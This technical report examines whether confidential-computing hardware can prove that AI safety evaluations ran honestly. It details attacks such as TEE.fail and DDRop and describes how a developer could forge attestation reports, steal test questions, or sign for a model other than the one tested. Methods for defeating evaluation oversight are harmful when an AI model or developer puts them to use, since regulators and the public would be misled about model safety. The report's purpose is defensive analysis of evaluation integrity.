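All five links can therefore fail at once without anything in the quote revealing the forgery. Intel's certificates endorse the signing key, as they would for an honest quote. The nonce is fresh because the developer signs after receiving it. The revocation list helps only if somebody has discovered the theft and reported the key. Reproducible builds and public reference values help honest readers, but they also give the forger the exact values to copy.

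A developer that forges a report can also steal the evaluator's questions. If the evaluator encrypts them with a public key from the forged report, the developer can read them. The developer could then train the model on the questions, withdraw from the test with an excuse, and later pass a genuine run.

Inventing a score is harder when the evaluator reads the answers, as AVERI did, because some model has to produce them. But the developer could run a more cautious model and sign the hash of the committed one.

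The Cambridge prototype had an advantage here, even though AWS Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel and AMD do. Only AWS can issue a Nitro report, so a developer could not produce one from a server in its own building. This does not rule out an attack by an Amazon employee with physical access.

### DDRop and the missing check for old data

TEE.fail only records memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack, disclosed in September, that changes what the memory contains. An interposer drops selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The researchers, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, compare the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

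The parts for the DDRop device cost $159, and someone can install it in minutes. An attacker who controls the server's software can then carry out the rest of the attack without touching the machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

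The most serious result for evaluations is a forged launch measurement. De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own VM, which could contain any software, and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of an approved VM. Intel's TDX module then issued a valid report for it. The run-time measurements would probably not reveal the forgery, because rogue start-up software could record the approved hashes without running the approved programs.

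The team also switched another party's VM into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and restored the original state. The VM's attestation status looked normal afterwards. An evaluator could therefore correctly confirm that debug mode was off and still have her questions copied. This second attack works only in TDX's default memory mode, while the forged measurement also works in Intel's stronger mode.

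The two attacks require different precautions. An attacker who steals a key with TEE.fail can use it to sign false reports on any computer, long after removing the equipment. DDRop needs the device in the server during the forgery, but replacing keys would not stop it because it doesn't steal any. DDRop's effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

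### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings. Intel said in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies responded similarly to DDRop a year later.

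Intel had already written in 2021 that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when an attacker has physical access. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel adds that people who rely on a platform should understand its physical protection.

This is a reasonable position for a company that rents a server from a large cloud. The Ritual engineer's post describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, so a stranger could not simply walk in with an interposer. An insider might, but colleagues could notice them bringing in the equipment, installing it on a live machine or recovering the data. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who sees confidential computing as a way to make handing over customers' data too expensive. She thinks a cloud company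 would be foolish to order such a theft, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

The argument is much weaker when a developer tests its own model in its own building. The guards work for the developer, which can open the server whenever it likes and has a reason to want a good score. An extracted key works on any computer, so the developer could also buy a second-hand machine and extract its key in an office, without touching the server that supposedly ran the test.

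Glaze's point about whistleblowers still has some force. A developer who forged a report this way would be committing deliberate fraud, and several employees would probably have to know. The developer could also improve a score in less conspicuous ways, such as publishing the best of many runs or training a model to behave well under test. So a physical attack is probably not the most likely way for a large developer to cheat. But attestation is meant to convince people who don't want to take the developer's word, and a signature that the developer could forge for $1,000 gives them little more reason to trust the report.

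Businesses with money at stake quickly reached a similar conclusion. Several blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid attestation report join. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could operate a machine or added them afterwards.

### A neutral host and a register of machines

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), which is separate from the similarly named Cambridge design, proposes running automated checks on secret source code inside a TEE. Its formal analysis excludes physical attacks. Imamura addresses them through the choice of host, which should be a neutral third party so that nobody with an incentive to cheat has physical access.

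For an AI evaluation, this means neither the developer nor the evaluator should hold the machine, since an evaluator could use the same attacks to steal the weights. A neutral host is hard to find because the largest cloud companies develop models themselves or invest in firms that do. The developer also has to let its weights leave its own infrastructure. Guarding the building does not protect against flaws such as Fabricked, which let a malicious host forge AMD reports using software alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD could at least release firmware updates for Fabricked.

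A developer that won't run every test on a neutral host might agree to repeat some of them there, chosen by lottery after it has published the results. If it had forged ten results and each had a one-in-five chance of selection, the chance of repeating at least one forged test would be about 89%. Because scores vary from run to run, the repeats would expose only large falsehoods.

Even with a neutral host, outsiders need evidence that the quote came from the host's machine. An ordinary TDX quote doesn't identify the building it came from. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that a remote verifier communicating with a confidential VM over a network cannot independently determine where the VM is, or whether someone is relaying its evidence from elsewhere. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports a related problem with encrypted connections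 to TEEs. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented a client from checking a genuine server and then sending data to a malicious one.

The missing evidence is a signature from whoever has custody of the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares what the large clouds provided when its author wrote in 2026:

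- Amazon signs the whole Nitro report, so the report itself shows that the program ran at AWS.
- Microsoft adds a certificate that places the VM in Azure, but the processor's launch measurement covers Microsoft's own software layer instead of the customer's operating system.
- Google adds no such signature to ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP quotes. The author says he could run Google's published firmware in his basement and get a quote that looked the same.

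Google's Confidential Space, which hosted the Gemini pilot, supplies a token signed by Google. If AVERI checked the original Intel quote itself, as suggested earlier, it would rely less on Google's verification service, but the quote alone would not show that the machine was in Google's data centre. The difference between the token and the quote hardly mattered in that pilot, because Google was both host and developer.

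Intel has specified a general solution, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. Every quote contains an identifier for the machine, and the operator signs a statement that it controls the machine with that identifier. Resetting the machine's attestation identity gives it a new identifier, so the old endorsement stops working. At the time of the post, Intel had not yet released the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse TEEs from several makers.

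An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a particular provider holds a particular machine. The post objects that such visits do not scale, which is true for a network with thousands of machines. But a single evaluation may need only one server, so an evaluator could keep a list containing just that machine. The objection does apply to link 5, since a public service with 10,000 GPUs would have about 1,250 eight-GPU servers to visit.

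A register records who has custody of a machine, but it can't show whether that party is honest. Intel points out that owners can prove which platforms they control. If the owner is the developer under test, that proof only confirms that the developer had the opportunity to cheat.

### Inspecting and sealing the server

If the model has to stay in the developer's building, somebody else could control the server for the length of the test. Such an arrangement might work as follows:

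1. An independent inspector brings the memory modules, checks the rest of the server and seals the case.
2. She has the machine's attestation identity reset and publishes the new identifier. A key that the developer extracted earlier belongs to the old identity and no longer passes.
3. She or a colleague watches the server throughout the test.
4. The signed report goes into a public log before anyone opens the case.
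5. The inspector has the identity reset again, and the log marks the identifier as retired.

The last two steps matter because the developer gets the server back. Without those steps, the developer could then extract the key and sign a second report with the same nonce and a better score. A reader with both reports could not tell from the signatures which one was genuine.

Watching the server during a 10,000-question test would not be a great burden, since the earlier estimate was 72 or 73 minutes on suitable hardware. A long agentic test would also need cameras and tamper-evident seals. Checking the server only afterwards would be a poor substitute because, according to KU Leuven (2025), someone with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving any trace. Inspection before the test can also fail, because an attacker might modify components in transit, as De Meulemeester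 and colleagues note.

An inspector standing beside the machine can check that nobody has added a device to the memory bus, but she still needs the signed attestation report to tell which weights the server has loaded and whether anyone has changed the harness. Outsiders would have to trust her account of the hardware, which is a narrower claim than "the developer's model passed" and much easier for a second inspector to check.

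### Revocation and redesigned memory

Once a key theft is known, Intel can revoke the machine's certificate, and verifiers will then reject new reports signed under it. But a thief has no reason to reveal the theft, and a forged report looks the same as a genuine one. Revocation also leaves older reports in doubt. If Intel revokes a certificate in June, a report from March could be genuine or forged. A public log can show that the report existed in March, but that only helps if someone also knows when the thief took the key.

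Revoking every vulnerable machine would mean rejecting the current generations of TDX servers. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future, because Intel has told them that it cannot replace the memory encryption with an update to the processor's internal code.

Fifth-generation Xeon processors and certain Xeon 6 models offer limited protection through a mode that adds cryptographic checks to encrypted memory. Intel recommends the mode against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM, but does not claim that it stops TEE.fail. DDRop can still forge a launch measurement with the mode on.

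A proper repair would restore freshness and randomised encryption at server scale. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes a way to do part of this. The memory chips would have their own keys, and the processor would authenticate each module at start-up and then protect the communication between them. The authentication adds only seconds. But the memory manufacturer would install the keys, so an outsider would have to trust that company as well as the existing makers.

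In October 2026, Intel announced plans to improve TDX with better attestation, cryptography that resists quantum computers, and TDX Connect, which protects traffic between a VM and devices such as accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel gave no dates for these improvements, and none of them, as described, changes how the processor encrypts memory. The end of SGX could matter more, because Intel's quoting and certification programs are themselves SGX enclaves, so later processors will need another way to sign TDX quotes. If Intel keeps the new signing key inside the processor, TEE.fail's method of obtaining it would no longer work, but DDRop's still would.

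AMD has announced hardware against physical attacks, but not for its server processors. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes three Versal chips, made for uses such as defence and industrial systems, with a layer of sensors that detects tampering from the back of the chip. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. Even if AMD added these sensors to its server processors, they would not detect a device on the memory bus, because they protect the chip itself.

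The forged evidence comes from the processor, so NVIDIA cannot solve the problem by encrypting more of its own traffic, as it has done between Blackwell GPUs. It could reduce reliance on the processor's evidence by having the GPU hash the weights in its own memory and sign the hash together with the model's outputs. A forger would then have to load the committed model into a real GPU and run it. NVIDIA's published list of GPU claims includes nothing like this, and even with such a signature, the GPU could not verify that the questions came from the agreed harness.

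## Trusting Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

A neutral host and a sealed server protect an evaluation from the people around the machine, but not from a flaw in the chips or from someone who has copied the chip maker's keys. heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* explains that, in theory, users of a TEE have to trust only the processor's manufacturer, which builds the signature chain into its hardware and firmware. Users of a GPU enclave must trust two manufacturers, Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU, and believe several things about each that they cannot check.

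### What a verifier takes on trust

| What the verifier believes | What happens if the belief is wrong | Could this falsify a result? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker created the keys in secret and put them only in genuine chips | Someone can sign reports for software that never ran | Yes |
| Nobody has a copy of those keys, or of the keys behind the maker's certificates | Same as above | Yes |
| The closed firmware and circuits work as the maker describes | The host may be able to read protected data, or to change it | Only if the host can change data or extract a key |
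| The reference values are correct | The verifier accepts bad firmware or rejects a good machine | Yes, in either direction |
| The revocation list is complete | A stolen key continues to pass | Yes |
| No government has forced the maker to help it | Any of the above | Yes |

A flaw that lets the host watch the VM without changing anything normally only leaks secrets. If the host works out some of the questions from the VM's pattern of memory reads, those questions are no longer secret, but the score is still the true result of that run. A leak can make scores untrustworthy only if it exposes a signing key or reveals questions early enough for the developer to train on them.

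Some of these beliefs have already proved wrong. Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, reports that a researcher extracted a root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors in March 2026. No update can fix this, because the key is stored in the chip's fuses. Gemini Lake is a range of low-cost PC processors, so the extraction doesn't directly threaten TDX servers, but it shows that keys can be extracted from fuses. The blog also lists a 2022 finding that SGX machines with known flaws kept their "trusted" status for months after the flaws became public.

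Specialists can overestimate the hardware's security. In August 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the confidential VMs they tested would detect replayed memory. A month later, the DDRop attack made a TDX server accept old data as new.

Chipmakers can also have secrets stolen. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers*, the ransomware gang INC Ransom claims to have taken 650 GB of NVIDIA's files, including firmware and debugging material. NVIDIA had not confirmed the theft when the article was published, and the gang's list of files doesn't mention signing keys. Design documents would not let anyone forge an attestation report, but they could make it easier to find a flaw.

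Government pressure is the hardest of these risks to assess. An intelligence agency would probably rather copy a model or a set of secret questions than fake a safety score. But a government that wanted foreign regulators to accept a model from its own country might have a reason to fake its score. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a European or Chinese verifier can't escape US government orders by switching from one to another.

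Verifiers could make some kinds of secret help from a vendor easier to notice by saving and comparing their copies of the manifests. If NVIDIA signed special firmware for one machine, the firmware's measurements would pass the check only if NVIDIA also supplied matching reference values, and the comparison could expose a value that only one verifier had received. It would not reveal a copied key or a back door in firmware that every customer uses.

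### The flaw in AMD's microcode check

A processor carries out program instructions using microcode, low-level code inside the chip that the maker can patch after sale. A patch can change what an instruction does for every program on the machine, including programs in a confidential VM. An AMD processor should therefore accept a patch only if AMD has signed it. AMD signs a short fingerprint of the patch, so the check is safe only if nobody can make a different patch with the same fingerprint.

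Google's security team found that outsiders could do this. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a thread on a security mailing list, reproduces Google's advisory on the flaw, CVE-2024-56161. AMD had computed the fingerprint with CMAC, a function that lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes to a message. Someone who knows the key can make two messages with the same fingerprint.

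Every processor needed the same key to perform the check, so a leak would undermine all the chips that shared it. Google's researchers, whose explanation Solar Designer quotes, noticed that an old Zen 1 processor used a key that was already public, the example printed in a NIST publication. AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4.

An attacker needed administrator rights on the host but did not have to open the server. Google demonstrated the flaw with a patch that made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. The patch also marked each number as invalid, so correctly written programs would ignore it. A malicious patch could do much more, and AMD acknowledges that the flaw could destroy the confidentiality and integrity of a VM under SEV-SNP. The host could therefore have changed an evaluation's result while the launch measurement still matched. The flaw also affected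 servers used with GPU enclaves. The H100 machine that Gu and colleagues studied, for example, had processors from one of the affected series.

AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates the AMD Secure Processor, a separate controller in the chip, so the new check is in place before the main cores can load a patch. The server's operator has to update the BIOS (the machine's start-up firmware) and restart. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*, Ubuntu's package updates only the SEV firmware that handles attestation, and the complete fix needs the BIOS update.

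A verifier can check for the repair in the attestation report, which includes the SEV-SNP firmware version number. The number should be at least 24 for AMD's Milan server processors and at least 23 for Genoa. A compromised server can't simply report a higher number, because AMD derives the key that signs the report partly from the firmware versions.

But the check was no help before the flaw became public. Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD gave its customers a patch on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025. (The computer maker ASUS had revealed it in January by listing the patch on a download page.) For the 131 days between Google's report and the joint disclosure, an unpatched server could pass attestation although Google and AMD knew that its host might have altered the processor. They had good reason to keep quiet, since early publication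 would have helped attackers.

AMD's first list of affected processors was also incomplete. AMD added Zen 5, its newest design, on 7 April, nine weeks after disclosure. An evaluator who moved a test to a Zen 5 server in March to avoid the flaw would still have been using an affected machine. This is another reason to publish the full attestation report, because its version numbers let readers check years later whether the machine had a flaw that nobody had announced when the test ran.

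Researchers have found several other ways for a host to attack confidential VMs using software alone. Unmitigated Risk calls CacheWarp, from 2023, the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. Heckler sends a VM malicious interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its work to handle an event. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, alters a value that programs on AMD processors use to find their place in memory. Attacks of this kind could change an evaluation's result. TDXRay is a more direct threat to secret questions. Researchers used it to reconstruct people's prompts to a language model word for word by watching how the software that splits text into tokens used the processor's cache. HyperTheft extracts model weights by observing encrypted data. Gu and colleagues note that protection against such flaws depends on installing firmware and microcode updates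 promptly, so a verifier needs to require recent versions.

### What outsiders found in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver and attestation tools, but not of the GPU's firmware or of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. Gu and colleagues could therefore watch data leave the confidential VM but could not see what happened to it inside the GPU. They traced six routes between the two, looking for anything that a malicious host could read or change:

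| Route | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management controller | The commands are encrypted, but the host can see and change their place in the queue, and so might reorder, repeat or skip some |
| Memory transfers through that controller | The data is encrypted, but the timing separates large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory errors | The host can see when a new report arrives, but not its contents |
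| Memory that the processor and GPU manage jointly | Some queues used during set-up are unprotected, though signatures should stop the GPU from running altered commands |
| Erasing memory after use | The host can read the commands and change the signals that say the job is finished |
| CUDA | Unknown, because the code is closed |

The paper describes the combined effect as a partial loss of integrity, but it doesn't demonstrate a way to change a model's answers. A host that skipped a management command would probably be more likely to crash the test than to produce a chosen score. The last row is a greater concern for an evaluation, because the weights, the prompts and the instructions for each calculation all travel through CUDA. Gu and colleagues intercepted CUDA's calls to a public encryption library and could see which keys it used. They infer that CUDA encrypts the important data, but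 describe this as reasoned speculation.

Gu and colleagues sent all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper does not mention a reply. They note that newer drivers use separate keys for erasing memory, whereas an earlier version reused an existing key. The driver does not yet use one of the new keys, and the researchers suspect that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the commands that the host can still read.

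These leaks occur because the host can also read the buffer shared by the VM and the GPU. A larger redesign, called Trusted I/O, could remove many of them by letting an approved GPU use the VM's protected memory directly. According to NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 590, both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on the shared buffer. Linux gained initial support for Trusted I/O in February 2026.

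NVIDIA took a more public part in a study of the equipment around the GPU. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) announced on 29 October that NVIDIA and Eclypsium, a hardware-security company, had shown how an attacker could change a model's reasoning without conventional security tools detecting it. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes a test in which a chatbot told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. In another test, the researchers remotely tampered with a model's weights and greatly raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan.

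The attacker has to reach, over the network, either the controller that administrators use to manage a server remotely or a data processing unit, a chip that helps run the data centre. Some security settings also have to be off. The attack takes less than a minute. NVIDIA told CNN that it had found nothing in the "hypothetical scenarios" that the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two outside experts found the work credible, and one compared it to other attacks that give a device direct access to memory.

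This matters for link 3 because the loader hashes the weights only once, before the test. If someone changed them in memory afterwards, the quote would still contain the committed hash. Confidential mode is supposed to prevent such changes. Eclypsium's attack needs protections to be off, so it is more a reason to use confidential mode than to avoid it.

### Whether a chip maker is a good witness

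*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) warned that the security of such hardware lacked independent testing. That is less true today, because CENSUS, Gu and colleagues, and the TEE.fail and DDRop teams have all tested parts of it, and most found serious weaknesses. But they all worked without inside access. An independent laboratory with access to the firmware's source code and the places where the manufacturers create their keys could test much more of what verifiers now have to take on trust.

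The case for trusting the chip makers is that they have less reason to lie than the developer does. Intel sells similar processors to banks, hospitals and competing AI companies. It gains little from one model's better safety score, and it could lose a large business if customers learned it had signed a false report. Unmitigated Risk likewise argues that someone other than the cloud company should verify attestation, whereas in the Gemini pilot the cloud company verified it.

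A chip maker with no stake in an evaluation's result is less likely than the developer to lie, but it may still be wrong about its own chips. AMD had no motive to weaken its microcode check, yet the check was flawed, and customers relied on it for years.

NVIDIA has a stake in some results. The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that the company has put much of its cash into cloud providers, suppliers and AI laboratories. NVIDIA also sells chips to many of these companies, so if a bad safety result delayed a major model, it could lose both as an investor and as a supplier. It also develops its own language models, and in a test of one of these it would be both the developer and the GPU maker. An evaluation report should disclose any such interest, as an auditor would.

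NVIDIA has the clearest financial interest of the three makers, but it would have difficulty faking a particular score alone, because Intel or AMD signs the hashes of the weights, the harness and the result. NVIDIA would need GPU firmware that recognised the test and altered the model's answers, along with reference values that matched that firmware. Intel could fake a score much more easily by certifying a false signing key.

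### Ways to need less trust

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation on two makers' hardware. This makes the result harder to forge, but it also makes the weights and questions more likely to leak. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 5% chance that someone has broken each maker's protection. If the two risks are independent and readers accept only results that agree, the chance that someone could forge both falls to 0.25%, but the chance that at least one machine leaks the weights or the questions rises to almost 10%.

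The real benefit would be smaller because the risks are not independent. TEE.fail extracted keys on both Intel and AMD servers, so a developer with physical access to both machines could forge both reports. Both servers would also normally contain the same kind of NVIDIA GPU. A second run therefore helps most against a flaw in only one maker's processors, such as the one in AMD's microcode check.

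Open firmware would let outsiders read the code behind a measurement, provided they could also rebuild it and get the same hash. It might have exposed AMD's mistake much sooner, since a reviewer could have recognised a key from a published standard. But outsiders can't tell from source code who has copies of the signing keys or whether the circuits match their design. Gu and colleagues make a smaller request, that NVIDIA explain why the host can still read 1,042 of the GPU's registers.

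An evaluator who reruns the test on her own machine doesn't have to trust a chip maker's signature. She checks that the weights match the committed hash, runs the agreed harness, and compares her score with the reported one. The answers may not match word for word, because different chips can produce slightly different outputs. This is easy with an open-weight model. If the weights are secret, the developer has to give them to her, which the enclave was meant to avoid, and outsiders have to trust her account of the rerun.

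A rerun could be easier after developers retire a model. They could promise to give the weights of each tested model to an independent archive at that point. If the weights matched the committed hash, the archive could repeat the evaluation. It might not detect a forged score until several years later, but a developer that expected the check would have more reason to be honest.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the makers' signatures from the evidence. Such a proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer could commit to its weights, run the model on a question, and publish a proof that those weights produced the answer. Anyone could check the proof on any computer, and a stolen Intel key would not help anyone forge one.

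The obstacle is computing time. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 KB. If each answer took 15 minutes on one GPU, proving 10,000 answers would take about 13 days on eight GPUs, compared with 72 minutes for the enclave run estimated earlier. A frontier model is far larger, so its proofs would take longer with the same method. Newer systems may be faster, but they would need to be hundreds of times faster to match the enclave.

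Proving only a sample would take much less computation. The developer would first commit to all 10,000 answers, and a public lottery would then pick 60 of them. At the same speed, eight GPUs could prove those 60 in about two hours. The sample would include at least one false answer about 95% of the time if the developer had falsified 5% of the answers, and about 45% of the time if it had falsified only 1%.

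These proofs also leave out much of what an enclave covers. They show that the model gave an answer, but not that the harness graded it fairly or that an agent ran in the agreed sandbox, unless the proof includes those programs too. Whoever creates the proof needs both the weights and the questions, so a developer working alone would see the evaluator's test. The parties could keep the questions secret by creating the proofs inside an enclave. If someone broke the enclave, the questions might leak, but the attacker still could not produce a valid proof of a false answer.

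## TPUs, Trainium and other accelerators in frontier AI development

Google trained Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own data centres, but the double-blind tests ran the model on an NVIDIA H100. *Double Blind Evals* does not explain how Google moved the model to the H100, or report any comparison of its answers there with those of the public service. The H100 ran Google's model server and Gemini software, so this software evidently works on both kinds of chip.

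It is less clear which chips run the public model. Google's model card lists TPUs only as the training hardware, and its benchmark scores come from a public API. But Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* calls the chips "the engine behind Gemini", so the public Flash-Lite probably runs on them at least some of the time. AVERI may therefore have tested the right weights on a type of chip that serves few of the model's users.

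Google could avoid this mismatch by testing the model on a TPU, but only if the TPU could give outsiders evidence comparable to the H100's.

### Where Gemini and Claude run

Google and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, depend heavily on non-NVIDIA chips. Google uses its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses both TPUs and Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. According to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*, AWS and Anthropic announced a 5-gigawatt data centre deal in 2026 to train and deploy Claude on Trainium. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that Anthropic's TPU deal will expand to 3.5 gigawatts of computing in 2027.

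For a single test, either company could copy its weights to a GPU enclave, as Google did. Link 5 is harder because the Cambridge protocol also runs the public service in enclaves, and no one will move several gigawatts of Claude workloads to NVIDIA servers for an audit. Users can get a proof with every answer only if the TPUs and Trainium chips have some way to provide it.

### What each platform can prove

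| Platform | Who signs the evidence | Links between chips | Can outsiders check it? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, B200 and B300, up to eight GPUs | The GPU, and Intel or AMD for the processor | Encrypted on B200 and B300, not on H100 | Yes | On sale |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | NVIDIA, for processor and GPU | NVIDIA promises encryption | Not yet demonstrated | Feature advertised |
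| NVIDIA A100 and older | Nobody, for the GPU | Unencrypted | No | Still in use |
| Google TPUs in Private AI Compute | Google's Titan security chip | Encrypted between servers; links between TPUs not described | Not yet | In use inside Google |
| Google TPU 8tx | Not published | Not published | Not published | Announced |
| AWS Trainium2 | AWS, for the VM | Outside the attestation | Only the VM's software | On sale |
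| AMD Instinct and Huawei Ascend | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | On sale |

Private AI Compute, which handles AI requests from phones, is Google's closest equivalent to a TPU enclave. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the service's ordinary servers use AMD's confidential VMs, while the Gemini models run on a "hardened TPU platform". TPUs have had this platform since Trillium, the sixth generation. Administrators cannot log in to the machines. The Titan chip anchors the start-up measurements, and servers attest to one another before they exchange encrypted data.

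Google itself decides whether the measurements are good. The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing the system at Google's request, 21 of them on the overall design, including the TPU platform. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes Borg Prime, a central program that coordinates jobs on Google's network. A server sends its attestation to Borg Prime and gets a signed token if the check succeeds. The other servers accept the token without examining the attestation. The phone relies on a public key built into its software, and Google's key store uses the matching private key only for a server that has a token.

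Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue employee but cannot protect them against Google as a whole, which could make Borg Prime issue false tokens. They consider this unavoidable, because whoever designs a chip can always build in a way to copy data out of it. The same is true of NVIDIA, but NVIDIA doesn't develop Gemini. If Gemini were tested on TPUs, Google would be approving the evidence about its own model.

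Google publishes the hashes of the system's server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any traffic, and it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. That would help with link 2. The ledger doesn't cover the weights, so an evaluator would still need a signed hash of them.

The TPU 8tx may offer more, since Google Cloud advertises it for "secure and confidential inference" by governments and regulated companies. Google Cloud still listed it as coming soon in mid-November 2026. Until Google publishes the format of the chip's attestation report and the reference values, an evaluator can't tell whether anyone outside Google would find the attestation convincing.

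In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The models draw on the technology behind Gemini, and NVIDIA says that Apple and Google built them together. Yet they run on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Intel processors with TDX (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple and Google also wrote an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it.

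None of the companies has said why they used GPUs instead of TPUs, and the reason may have been supply or software. But Apple promises that outsiders can verify its servers, and it would have had trouble keeping that promise on a platform where Google checks its own attestations. The project also shows that a public service with Gemini-related models can run in GPU enclaves. The Gemini pilot could not show this because it used only a single H100.

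Google's confidential products for other customers also use NVIDIA chips. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) lists the H100 and the smaller RTX PRO 6000, but no TPU. It also announces that Intel's attestation service can now verify Confidential Space, the service that hosted the Gemini pilot. AVERI could use Intel's service in a future test instead of relying on Google to verify the evidence, but it would still depend on Google's operating system.

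### What AWS signs for a Trainium server

AWS gives outsiders more evidence than Google does, but that evidence covers only the VM. Its older assurance was a promise about Nitro, the hardware and software system that runs Amazon's cloud. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), the company said that no Amazon employee has any mechanism to access a customer's Nitro VM or the data that the customer sends to an accelerator such as Trainium.

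Since September 2025, customers have been able to check part of this themselves. AWS lets a customer build a machine image with a measurement of all its contents (AWS, 2025). A security module called NitroTPM then supplies a measurement of the VM that started. If the two match, AWS's key service can release the key to the weights. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the proof covers drivers as well as other software. That is an advantage over NVIDIA's GPU check, which accepted a modified driver.

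AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists Trainium2 servers. A July 2026 version for Amazon's European cloud did not list Trainium3.

For an evaluation, the measured image would contain the loader and the harness. The loader would hash the weights, as on an H100 server, and add the hash to the module's running measurements. Links 2, 3 and 4 would then depend on software that a reviewer can read. Link 1 would be only half complete, because the signature identifies the VM but not the Trainium chip or its firmware, so the verifier would have to trust AWS about those.

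AWS's assurances have some support. AWS (2026) cites NCC Group's 2023 review of its security claims and a new component whose isolation of VMs it has verified mathematically. The proof covers the separation between VMs, but not what happens inside a Trainium chip. AWS would also be vouching for a customer, Anthropic, that has agreed to use gigawatts of its chips, so it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

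NitroTPM doesn't work on Outposts, the racks that AWS installs in customers' own buildings. This helps the verifier because a developer can't get a valid signature from a server on its own premises.

AMD's Instinct GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips need the same scrutiny. An SEV-SNP report attests to a VM on an AMD CPU, and it would look equally valid if the attached GPU were running altered firmware. Before relying on either company's accelerators, a verifier should ask for the same kinds of evidence that the H100 supplies, and treat the chip as unattested if any kind is missing.

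### Models that need more than eight GPUs

The largest models present a different problem. NVIDIA's confidential mode for its HGX B200 and B300 servers covers at most eight GPUs, but developers increasingly use racks in which 72 GPUs work almost as one machine.

In the GB200 version of these racks, NVIDIA combines Blackwell GPUs with its own Grace processor. Grace supports neither Intel's TDX nor AMD's SEV-SNP, so the racks lack the confidential VM on which a GPU enclave is usually built. AWS lists its GB200 servers as compatible with NitroTPM. A verifier can therefore get AWS's signature for the software in the VM, as on Trainium, but this doesn't make the rack an enclave.

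NVIDIA promises confidential computing across the whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which would solve the technical problem but leave NVIDIA as the only company vouching for the hardware. Today's GPU enclaves also need a signature from the CPU maker, Intel or AMD, but NVIDIA makes both the CPU and the GPU in a Vera Rubin rack. A stolen or misused NVIDIA key could therefore be enough to fake an evaluation score.

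The alternative is to join several ordinary servers, which the partners in the Gemini pilot plan to try next. If a model needed four servers with eight H100s each, the verifier would have to check four processor quotes and 32 GPU reports. Each server would hash the quarter of the weights it holds, and the published h_W would be a hash of the four hashes in order.

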